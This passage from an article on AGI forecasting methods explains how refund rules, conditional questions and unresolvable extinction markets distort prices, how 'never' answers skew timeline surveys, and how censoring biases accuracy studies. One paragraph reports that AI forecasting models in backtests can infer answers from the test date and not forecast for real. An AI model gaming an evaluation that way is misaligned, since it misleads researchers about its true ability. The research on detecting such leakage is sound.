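| Only false claims of AGI | 30% | 30% | 40% | 43% |
| Some false claims and some real AGI | 20% | 30% | 50% | 29% |
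| Only real AGI | 10% | 20% | 70% | 12.5% |

Her belief about AGI is the same in every row. Under Reeves's alternative, moderators would resolve a disputed case at their estimate of the probability that AGI had arrived. In the middle row, AGI has arrived in 10 of the 30 percentage points she assigns to ambiguous outcomes, so a fair estimate would be about a third. A Yes share would then be worth 20 + 30 × 1/3 = 30 cents, which matches the 30% probability she gives to AGI.

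A copy of the market from 2026 shows a price of 50%. It has so few traders that the price isn't strong evidence. Even with many traders, a 50% price would show only that they thought a clear Yes was as likely as a clear No. They might give each a 50% chance, or give each a 5% chance and expect a 90% chance of a refund.

### Conditional questions

A conditional pair on Metaculus links two existing yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. Users forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves Yes and once assuming it resolves No. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose assumption was false. Metaculus scores the other forecast as an ordinary yes-or-no question once the child resolves.

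Suppose the parent question is whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, and the child question is whether American unemployment will exceed 10% in 2032. Ruth assigns the following probabilities to the four combinations of answers.

| | Unemployment above 10% | Unemployment 10% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 12% | 28% |
| No AGI by then | 6% | 54% |

There is a 60% chance that Metaculus will annul the "if Yes" forecast, so Ruth's best answer to it is 12%/(1 − 0.60) = 30%. The "if No" forecast has a 40% chance of annulment, so her best answer there is 6%/(1 − 0.40) = 10%. Annulment makes these the right answers because the pair is meant to collect conditional probabilities. A headline that reported a 30% chance of mass unemployment would be wrong, since Ruth's overall figure is 12% + 6% = 18%. The gap between 30% and 10% doesn't prove that AGI would cause the unemployment,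 because something else, such as an investment boom, could affect both.

Another problem with conditional markets is that they tie up traders' money in bets that will probably be void. Say that an "if Yes" market with refunds stands at 20%, while Ruth believes 30%, and she thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Buying a Yes share gains her 10 cents on average if AGI arrives by then and nothing if it doesn't, so her expected gain is 40% × 10 = 4 cents. But the 20 cents she pays would earn at least 4.3 cents in interest over the four years at 5%, so she does better not to correct the price. If she thought AGI had only a 5% chance of arriving by then, her expected gain would be half a cent.

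Two ordinary markets can replace a conditional one. If "AGI by 2030 and high unemployment" trades at 12 cents and "AGI by 2030" trades at 40, dividing the first price by the second gives a 30% chance of high unemployment if AGI arrives by 2030. Neither market has to be cancelled if AGI doesn't arrive, but small pricing errors matter more. If the first price were 14 cents instead of 12, the result would rise to 35%.

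### Why nobody can collect on human extinction

If AI killed everyone, no trader would be alive to use the payout from a Yes share on human extinction, and a scoring site would have no forecasters left to score. For forecasters, extinction would therefore have the same effect as cancelling the question, whatever the question's rules.

A question about human extinction can be scored only if people survive and it resolves No, so the forecast with the best expected score is 0%, however likely the forecaster thinks extinction is. On Metaculus's Baseline score, someone who honestly forecasts 20% gets +68 if humanity survives, while someone who forecasts 1% gets +99.

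This makes it hard to interpret will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), a Metaculus question that stood at 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters. The forecasters may have believed 2%, but the scores gave them no reason to go higher. The question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036, and five years can have passed since AGI by then only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. It belongs to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions that focuses on futures in which AGI doesn't cause human extinction. Forecasts on the other questions are in effect conditional on survival, since otherwise nobody would score them.

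A related Metaculus question is whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Because the threshold is above zero, there could be survivors to resolve it Yes, but they probably wouldn't do so. In October 2025, the forecast probability was also 2%.

The market price can be too high as well as too low. Buying No on extinction is safe in every outcome that matters to the trader, but it ties up money until the question resolves. With ten years to go and 5% interest available elsewhere, holding No to the end earns more than the interest only if Yes costs more than 39 cents. Traders can also buy Yes without expecting a payout, hoping to sell it next year to someone more worried. The price then depends on how people expect opinion to change.

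Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* invites people to trade in a collection of markets on human extinction from AI. A commenter described many of them as "mana-weighted polls", because traders can't benefit from a Yes. The collection also includes markets on events that would come before extinction, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky announcing that he is more than 50% sure AI will kill everyone within a year. Yudkowsky is a writer on AI safety who expects smarter-than-human AI to cause extinction unless safety research makes a breakthrough. If he made the announcement, traders would have time to collect their winnings.

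Manifold allows extinction markets, but its guidelines use "Will all humans die by AI?" as an example of a market that can never resolve. Moderators can exclude such markets, and markets that could resolve only one way, from the site's competitive leagues. They can also stop the usual subsidies, which for the first 50 traders total 250 mana for the creator and 1,000 mana for people to trade against. A market that seems valuable may keep its subsidies.

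### Markets that assume humanity survives

A market creator can avoid the problem by asking what happens if people survive. Matthew Barnett did this in Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, a market on whether Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong. Once AI systems receive a larger share of the world's income than human workers do, Yudkowsky has 24 months to make a clear public admission. The market resolves No if he doesn't, and N/A if every human dies in that time.

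No moderator would be left to carry out the N/A clause, but because of it traders should estimate the probability of an admission given survival. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction, a 24% chance of an admission and a 56% chance of survival without one would forecast 24/80, or 30%. Someone who gives those outcomes 90%, 3% and 7% would forecast 3/10, also 30%. The risk of extinction therefore can't be inferred from the market's price of 34%. The rules don't make an exception for Yudkowsky's death, so on a plain reading the market would resolve No if the economy became mostly automated after he died.

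Yudkowsky's own, larger Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, asks what the reason will be. An outcome is "okay" if existing people avoid death and other awful fates, and the future achieves at least 20% of its potential value. In one copy, the leading answer, at 16%, was that ordinary training methods simply work. If a trader thinks an okay outcome is 25% likely, that answer's overall probability is 16% × 25% = 4%.

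Yudkowsky's market might not be cancelled. Its description has no N/A clause and doesn't explain what happens if the outcome isn't okay. If everyone died, the market would never resolve. If people survived but the outcome wasn't okay, none of the answers would fit, and N/A would be the obvious choice. In July 2025, a side market on Manifold gave a 29% chance that Yudkowsky's market would resolve N/A, though traders could collect on that market, too, only if someone survived to resolve it.

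One commenter on Yudkowsky's market expected it to predict poorly because "you can't collect if you're dead". That matters less here than in a market on extinction, since the question is only about okay outcomes. The long wait is a bigger problem, because the market closes in 2200 and a determined trader can move prices a long way before anyone has a good reason to correct them. In a version where users wrote the answers, the two leading answers, including "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", both promoted the ideas of a single trader, Krantz.

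Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* was designed to be cancelled first and resolved later, so that traders' mana would not be tied up until 2060. Traders bet for about a week on what would have contributed to humanity's survival. The market then resolved N/A and returned their mana. If people are still around in 2060, a moderator is supposed to reverse the cancellation, restore everyone's stakes and have experts grade each answer from 0 to 100%; otherwise, the market stays N/A.

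The creator hoped for something like a poll weighted by how much people were willing to spend. One commenter objected that traders would face no consequences for bad answers, whereas traders in Yudkowsky's market at least gain or lose as prices move. Afterwards the creator called it a "weird experiment" and wasn't sure it had produced much insight. The plan also depends on traders still having the mana in 2060, because anyone who has spent it could end up with a negative balance when the moderator reverses the cancellation.

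## Timeline surveys in which some forecasters answer never or N/A

A timeline survey can miss the views of people who doubt that AGI will ever arrive, and the risk depends on the form of the question. Researchers can fix a probability and ask for a year, such as the year by which there is a 50% chance of AGI, or they can fix a year and ask for a probability, such as the chance of AGI by 2050. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the participants received the first form and half received the second.

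Everyone can answer the second form, because 0% is an acceptable answer. The first form has no numerical answer for someone who thinks the chance of AGI ever arriving is below the stated level. Ruth puts that chance at 90%, so she can't name a year by which AGI is 95% likely. Omar puts it at 45%, so he can't even name a median year, by which AGI would be 50% likely.

Forecasters who answer "never" can be common. Participants at AI@50, a 2006 conference, were polled on when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% chose "Never" and another 41% chose "More than 50 years". Many respondents were probably students, and some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts believed. But if the poll had accepted only years, the respondents who chose "Never" could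 not have given that answer.

### Two blanks in a table of eight

Samotsvety (2023) is a clear example of such a survey. Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with a published track record, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. On 21 January 2023, its members met to update their AGI forecasts for Epoch, a research group that studies AI progress. They counted AGI as having arrived once someone developed a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts.

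Eight forecasters answered in both forms. These are some of their answers.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2100 | Year of 50% probability | Year of 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 78% | 2034 | N/A |
| F3 | 28% | 87% | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 93% | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 91% | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 80% | 2035 | N/A |
| F7 | 33% | 80% | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
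| F9 | 23% | 67% | 2060 | 2250 |
| Published mean | 31% | 81% | 2041 | 2164 |

Forecasters F1 and F6 entered N/A because each put the chance of AGI ever arriving between 80% and 90%. The published mean of 2164 is the average of the other six forecasters' answers, but the 81% in the same row includes all eight.

The two forecasters with no year for 90% gave the highest probabilities for 2030 and the earliest years for 50%. Both explained that they did not reach 90% because a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving. F6 added that more advanced AI could itself raise that risk, for example if it were used to control nuclear weapons. A reader who saw only the 90% column would not know that these two forecasters expected AGI soonest.

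A median can include F1 and F6, who gave no year, if their answers rank after every dated one. The other six forecasters answered 2075, 2088, 2120, 2200, 2250 and 2250, so their median is 2160, midway between 2120 and 2200. With F1 and F6 ranked last, the middle two of the eight answers are 2200 and 2250 and the median is 2225, so leaving out those two forecasters makes the median 65 years earlier.

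The mean can include N/A answers only if someone chooses a year to stand for them, much as a market's mean depends on the year that stands for its last answer. Using 3000 for N/A gives a mean of 2373, and using 10,000 gives 4123. The median is 2225 in both cases.

Averages of distant years can mislead even when no answers are blank. Samotsvety also published a 95% interval for the year of 90% probability, calculated as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. It runs from 2008 to 2320, which starts 15 years before the forecasters met. The formula treats dates as equally likely to fall far before the mean and far after it, but a forecast can't be earlier than the present and can be arbitrarily late.

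### Medians that assume AGI arrives this century

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids blanks by splitting the question in two. Its spring 2026 survey first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked panelists what year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, and superforecasters, who predicted accurately in earlier forecasting tournaments. Of the experts and superforecasters who took part, 264 had also completed the panel's first survey in 2025.

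The experts' conditional median was 2050, with a 25% probability of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100.

The other 20% covers AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that never arrives, and AGI that most of the panel does not recognise. The definition makes the last two outcomes more likely by limiting the system's running cost to five times that of the equivalent human labour. A system that could do every desk job at ten times the cost of human labour would not count.

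The unconditional chance by 2050 is about 40%. The heading above these results in the institute's article omits the condition, so a reader would naturally take its phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" to mean a 50% chance.

We can estimate how far the plain median might be from 2050 by imagining one expert who gave the median answer to every question. This expert's plain probability is 80% × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 80% × 75% = 60% by 2065, so the plain median lies between those years. It is the date when the conditional probability reaches 50/80, or 62.5%, which is about 2057 if we spread the probability evenly between the two years.

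The table repeats this for experts with the same conditional dates but different probabilities that AGI arrives in time.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Conditional probability at the plain median | Plain median |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 56% | about 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | about 2057 |
| 67% | 75% | 2065 |
| 50% | 100% | end of the century |
| Below 50% | none | after 2100, or never |

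The panel's plain median is harder to determine, because the 80% and the 2050 may come from different experts. It could be anywhere from 2050 to 2100. The lower limit holds because no expert's plain median is earlier than their conditional one, and the upper limit holds because at least half of the experts gave AGI an 80% chance or more of arriving by 2100.

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Conditional median | Plain median |
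|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2040 | after 2100, or never |
| B | 80% | 2080 | between 2080 and 2100 |
| C | 95% | 2050 | a little after 2050 |

The middle answers in the first two columns are 80% and 2050, as in the real survey, but the middle plain median is B's, in the 2080s or 2090s. The real panel's middle plain median is probably much closer to 2057, because A and C hold rather odd views. A, for example, doubts that AGI will come this century but expects it early if it does. The institute could find the real figure by estimating a plain median for each panelist, placing panelists who don't have one at the end of the ranking, and publishing the middle one.

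### The institute's earlier tournament

In 2022 the institute asked about AGI in both forms during its four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, reports the participants' median forecasts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Date question: median, with years of 5% and 95% probability |
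|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035 to 2120) |
| Experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029 to 2097) |

The probabilities are for the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. They allow for the possibility that this never happens, and the superforecasters put about 25% on a date after 2100 or never. The date question was about a single system that could pass several tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. Forecasters had to give a year by which they thought such a system was 95% likely to exist, so anyone who saw a 10% chance that it would never exist could not answer honestly.

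If we draw a straight line between the probabilities for 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters reach 50% in about 2077 and the experts in about 2056. Those dates are 17 and 10 years later than the medians from the date question. The different question formats may partly explain the gaps, but so may the different events, since Bostrom could take years to declare a system AGI after it passed all the tests. The groups were also small: about 30 superforecasters and at most 24 experts answered each question.

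A survey after the tournament suggests how much the definition matters. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the 20.5% for Bostrom's announcement by 2050.

Probabilities by fixed years make surveys easier to compare. In 2026, the superforecasters' conditional median was 2047, which corresponds to an unconditional probability of roughly 40% by 2047. That is about twice what the tournament's superforecasters gave for 2050. The experts' probability for 2050 fell from 45.5% to about 40%, but this is weak evidence that experts became more sceptical, because the panel was different and the definition now includes a cost limit.

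### "Never" as 100,000,000 years

Surveys of AI researchers test the two forms better, because the organisers assign the forms at random and keep the definition the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. One main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047.

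Asking participants for probabilities instead of years doubled the time until their forecasts reached 50%, from 17 years to 34. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any processing, which show the same gap.

| Participants who named years | Participants who gave probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance in 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
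| 50% chance in 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance in 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

Asking for the year when the probability reaches 90% suggests that it will get that high, which might lead doubters to name a distant year when they really think "never". That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is just as large at 10%, a level hardly anyone would doubt the probability will reach. Whatever the cause, someone who compares medians from the two forms could mistake the difference for a change of opinion.

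A few participants wrote "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years, whereas in the 2022 edition of the survey they had used the longest wait that any other participant gave. The mean answer for 90% probability was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Four answers of 100,000,000 years among the 875 people who received this form would produce almost exactly that mean, so fewer than one participant in 200 seems to account for nearly all of it.

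The published forecast avoids this problem because Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of years. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves at each date. Someone who thinks the milestone will never come contributes a probability near zero to the average for 2047, whether "never" is entered as a thousand years or a hundred million. They found that the choice of number made no difference to their analysis.

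The fitting can still misrepresent a person who answers "never" only at 90%. The researchers used gamma distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can match two answers exactly but usually not three, and it always approaches 100%. Ruth would answer 1 year for 10%, 6.5 years for 50%, and never for 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve matches her first two answers but does not reflect the third.

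| By the end of | What Ruth believes | Her fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2049 | 75% | 91% |
| 2079 | 85% | over 99% |
| Ever | 90% | 100% |

The fitted curve no longer reflects her doubts and reaches 90% in 2048. Adamczewski found real cases of this. One participant expected a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he used more flexible curves that passed through all three answers, though, the combined forecast barely changed. Because so few people answered "never", the poor fits matter much more for studying individual answers than for the headline estimate of 2047.

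The wording also removed one good reason for answering "never", because participants had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, quotes the same assumption from a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists that survey's median years for 10%, 50% and 90% as 2022, 2040 and 2075. F1 and F6 could probably have named a year for 90% under the no-disruption assumption, since it rules out the catastrophes behind their N/A answers. The medians from both surveys are therefore conditional too, although the condition still allows for machines never getting good enough.

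### How to publish the answers

The safest remedy is to publish probabilities by fixed years, because these include every forecaster, even those who would answer "never". Samotsvety, for example, gave 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Researchers who asked for years can still publish such probabilities by fitting curves to the answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, reports the results of a 2019 survey both ways. The main sample's forecast reached 50% in 2060, with 5% by 2030 and 34% by 2050.

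Surveys that ask about a list of fixed years don't distinguish AGI arriving after the last year from AGI never arriving, and neither do surveys that use an open-ended date range. Adding a question about whether AGI will ever arrive separates the two.

If a quarter of respondents give AGI no chance of ever arriving, the averaged probability can't rise above 75%, so there is no year in which it reaches 80%, even if everyone else is certain of AGI by 2040. The 2023 survey's forecasts for the automation of every occupation show a similar effect. In Adamczewski's calculation, the averaged forecast reaches 50% in 2110 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a sceptical minority holds it down. Most participants' curves are near 100% by 2500.

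A survey can also report how many forecasters never reach a given probability level. "Two of the eight never reach 90%; the other six average 2164" would have described Samotsvety's last column accurately. Each level needs its own count, since all eight forecasters reached 50%. But a journalist or another researcher may leave out the count and copy only the year.

Medians that rank "never" after every year include the doubters in the forecast. They need no stand-in year, and if at least half of the group gives no date, the published answer should be "never reaches this level". Adamczewski prefers medians partly because the median of the years and the median of the probabilities give the same forecast, though he has very low confidence that medians are better than averaged probabilities. However, medians hide how many people said "never". If F1 and F6 had both answered 2300, the median year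 for 90% would still have been 2225.

A group that wants a headline year should therefore publish the median year and the number of forecasters who gave one, alongside the probabilities by fixed years. Samotsvety's headline would have been a 50% chance of AGI by 2038, based on answers from all eight forecasters. The 90% year would have been 2225, with two of the eight never reaching that probability.

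## Measuring accuracy while AGI questions remain unresolved

Most questions about when AGI will arrive are still open, so nobody can fully score the forecasts on them. Researchers who want to measure the accuracy of AGI forecasters have to rely on resolved questions, which can be a misleading sample.

Accuracy is hard to measure on open questions because they are censored, meaning we know only that the event hasn't happened yet. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before some patients have relapsed. If they studied only the patients who had relapsed, they would conclude that the disease always comes back and that it does so quickly.

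### Why early results are all Yes

Suppose 100 questions open at the start of 2025 with a deadline at the end of 2034. Each has a 50% chance of resolving Yes, spread evenly over the decade, so about five resolve Yes every year.

| At the end of | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| 2029 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| 2033 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| 2034 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A forecaster who said 50% on all 100 questions was exactly right, because half of them eventually resolve Yes. But at the end of 2029 only 25 have resolved, all of them Yes, so she looks much too cautious. Her average Brier penalty on those 25 is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for a second forecaster who said 90% on every question. Once the deadline has passed and all 100 questions count, her penalty is still 0.25, while the second forecaster's has risen to 0.41.

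The bias is harder to spot when the sample also includes questions with short deadlines. Suppose another 100 questions opened at the same time, each with a one-year deadline and a 20% chance of Yes. By the end of 2029, 20 have resolved Yes and 80 No. Adding the 25 early Yeses from the ten-year questions gives 45 Yeses out of 125 resolved questions. Perfect forecasts add up to only 100 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.5 = 32.5, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that forecasters had expected too few events.

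The simplest correction is to group questions by their original deadline and exclude each group until its deadline has passed. All 100 ten-year questions would then enter the sample together in 2035. If forecasters also gave probabilities for earlier dates, researchers can check those forecasts sooner. A forecaster who was right about the whole decade would have given each question a 25% chance of resolving Yes by the end of 2029, and 25 of the 100 had resolved Yes by then. This comparison works because it also includes the questions that were still open.

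AI forecasters can exploit the same bias. Researchers often test them with a backtest, in which a model receives only information from before a past date and forecasts events whose outcomes are now known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model with information that the test is being held in 2025 can infer that the answer is No. If a test held in 2026 included a resolved question on whether AGI would arrive before 2031, the answer would have to be Yes.

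Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers like this. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test, which would exclude almost every long-range AGI question.

### The 2021 study of Metaculus's AI questions

A study published in July 2021 collected all 259 questions that Metaculus listed under artificial intelligence and examined whether forecasters had expected too much progress or too little. It used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through the time each question was open, so each question counted once, when its answer was usually still uncertain. This method suits short questions better than long ones. Barnett's question about the first general AI system was originally set to close in 2199, so its quarter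 mark would have come in 2065.

The results cover 64 resolved questions.

| Type of question | Resolved questions analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 | 6 events came earlier than forecast |
| Numeric | 16 | 8 showed faster or less safe progress than forecast, and 8 the opposite |
| Yes or no | 41 | 11 resolved Yes, when the median forecasts implied about 17 |

Seven of the 41 date questions had resolved by 2021. Most of the 41 had distant dates, so the ones that had resolved by then were bound to be mainly those with early events. Five of the seven events came before the forecasters' lower quartile, but because of this selection effect, that is weak evidence that AI was progressing faster than forecasters expected. To account for the effect, the study checked how likely forecasters had thought each of the 41 questions was to resolve by 2021.

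| Forecast chance of resolving by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |

Accurate forecasts would imply between 6 and 16 resolutions, depending on where in each band the forecasts fell. Seven questions resolved, near the bottom of that range. So when the open questions are included, the evidence of unexpectedly fast progress disappears, and there is a slight hint that progress was slower than expected. Even that is uncertain, because one question in the top row perhaps should have resolved already.

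The yes-or-no questions gave the clearest sign that forecasters had expected too much. If the median forecasts had been right and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer Yeses. But the questions weren't independent, since a slow year for AI would affect many of them at once. The chance also rises to 25% if we use the lower quartile of the forecasts instead of the median.

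The Brier score on these questions was 0.2027, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. If the same forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, their expected score would have been 0.2032. An average score can therefore look fine even when the forecasts are biased in one direction.

On the numeric questions, the forecasters were overconfident. Only 2 of the 16 answers fell between the forecasters' lower and upper quartiles, when about half should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would do that badly about once in 480 attempts.

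In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) reports weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards expecting faster progress. Censoring probably didn't create that result, because it adds early Yeses to the sample, which would make forecasters look as if they had expected too little progress. It also could have had little effect on the yes-or-no questions, whose horizons were all under a year, with a median of 77 days.

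Delays in resolving questions that are already due are a bigger worry. The person who wrote many of the open AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but hadn't done so 18 months later. The study's results cover only 64 questions, so the overdue ones could change its findings. If most of them should have resolved No, forecasters were even more overoptimistic about progress than the study found, but if most should have resolved Yes, the bias may not exist.

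### What later studies found

Prieto examined a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes in which 69 of 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters were not biased overall, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Most of these questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. Censoring matters less here, because a question about a benchmark score on a given date can resolve whether the score is high or low. The 42 unresolved questions still limit the study, since the horizons ranged from six months to more than six years and the longest questions resolve last.

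By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to four AI results that occurred, three on benchmarks and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

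The Olympiad result is the most striking and the most vulnerable to censoring. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But forecasters were predicting the year of the first AI gold medal, so without one the question would have stayed open and been left out of the results. The low forecasts were still a miss, but a fair count would also include the tournament's other date questions whose events have not happened yet.

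The tournament's question on whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists is still open. Accuracy on the resolved questions doesn't help much in choosing between long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people that avoided censoring by giving every question the same deadline, the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity benchmark, forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Only one question failed to resolve, because OpenAI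 had dropped the risk category it concerned.

Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They did about as well as the others on the questions for 2025. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even when every question in a set has resolved, the results may therefore not show whose AGI dates are more accurate. Someone may expect high benchmark scores and still think that AGI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities AGI needs.

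### Partial scores for open questions

An AGI question can provide some evidence about forecasters' accuracy before it resolves. If 2027 ends without AGI, that counts against forecasters who expected it by then. Ruth gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and therefore a 90% chance of not arriving, so her log score so far would be ln 0.9 = −0.11. Someone who gave it a 50% chance would score lower, at ln 0.5 = −0.69.

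Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) set out the general rule in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. The scores below use c for the date of the check, f(t) for the height of the forecaster's probability curve at date t, and F(c) for the forecaster's probability of AGI by c.

AGI arrives at a date t, no later than c: score = ln f(t)

AGI has not arrived by c: score = ln(1 − F(c))

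Metaculus does the same when a date question reaches the end of its range. Here, the range effectively ends on the date of the check.

The rule is proper as long as researchers score both resolved and open questions and the date of the check doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If they scored only the open questions, a forecast of a 0% chance of AGI by 2027 would score best, whatever the forecaster believed.

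Even a proper scoring rule tests only the part of the forecast before the check, so at the end of 2027 it can't distinguish someone who expects AGI in 2029 from someone who thinks it impossible. Jonkers and colleagues prove that such scores can identify the true distribution only for the period that the data cover. Sceptics will have the best scores for as long as AGI doesn't arrive.

A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site, proposed using the partial score as a limit on the final one. The probability that AGI arrives in a particular later year is the probability that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, multiplied by the probability of that year given that it hasn't. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

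ln P(AGI in 2033) = ln P(none by the end of 2027) + ln P(AGI in 2033, given none by the end of 2027)

A probability can't be more than 1, so the last term can't be more than zero, and a forecaster who has scored −0.69 so far can't finish above −0.69. That forecaster can still finish first, however. Suppose Vera gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance of arriving in 2033, while Ruth gave 2033 only 4%. If AGI arrives in 2033, Vera will finish ahead of Ruth.

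| | Ruth | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the end of 2027, without AGI | −0.11 | −0.69 |
| Added if AGI arrives in 2033 | −3.11 | −0.92 |
| Final score | −3.22 | −1.61 |

Vera is well behind after 2027 and well ahead in the end.

The limit holds for a list of separate years, but not for Metaculus's date questions, where the score is the logarithm of a curve's height. That height can be greater than 1, so the score can be positive. If Vera had put her remaining 50% on 2033, on a question covering 53 years, the curve's height there would be 0.5 × 53 = 26.5. Her final score would be ln 26.5 = 3.28, which is above the limit of −0.69.

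Partial scores also separate forecasters slowly. If Omar spreads his 10% chance of AGI by 2030 evenly over four years, he gives 2.5% to 2027 and scores −0.03 at the end of that year, only 0.08 better than Ruth. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, his lead would be 0.41. The LessWrong post similarly objects that if part of a bet were paid out early, the payments would be tiny or would come shortly before the question closed anyway. It adds that they could give forecasters bad incentives that would be hard to remove.

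### Closing a question early

When a question with a deadline resolves Yes early, Metaculus brings the close date forward and gives a score of zero for the rest of the scheduled period, so a forecaster who was right may receive a surprisingly small score.

If early resolution didn't reduce the score, forecasters could exploit questions that can resolve early with only one answer. Metaculus gives the example of whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only if the answer is Yes. Forecasters could start near 100% and lower their forecasts later. They would gain a lot from an early landing, and if there was no landing, their high forecasts would make up only a small part of a long average.

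Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out how large the distortion could be on Good Judgment Open, which at the time averaged Brier scores only over the period a question was actually open. Take a question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving No after a year. A forecaster states p for the first two weeks and 0% after that. The expected penalty is

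0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The factor of 2/52 is the share that two weeks make up of the year the question lasts if it resolves No. The penalty is lowest when p is 74%, although the true probability is 10%. If the two weeks also count as 2/52 of a year when the question resolves Yes, the best forecast is 10% again. Metaculus does this by counting the remaining time as zero.

The same flaw would distort an AGI question. Suppose Ruth forecasts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 on a question that opens at the start of 2027, and her score is averaged only over the time the question is open. After one month without AGI, she believes the chance is just under 40%, but she would expect the best score from forecasting 72%. After a year without AGI, she believes the chance is 33%, but she would expect the best score from forecasting 48%.

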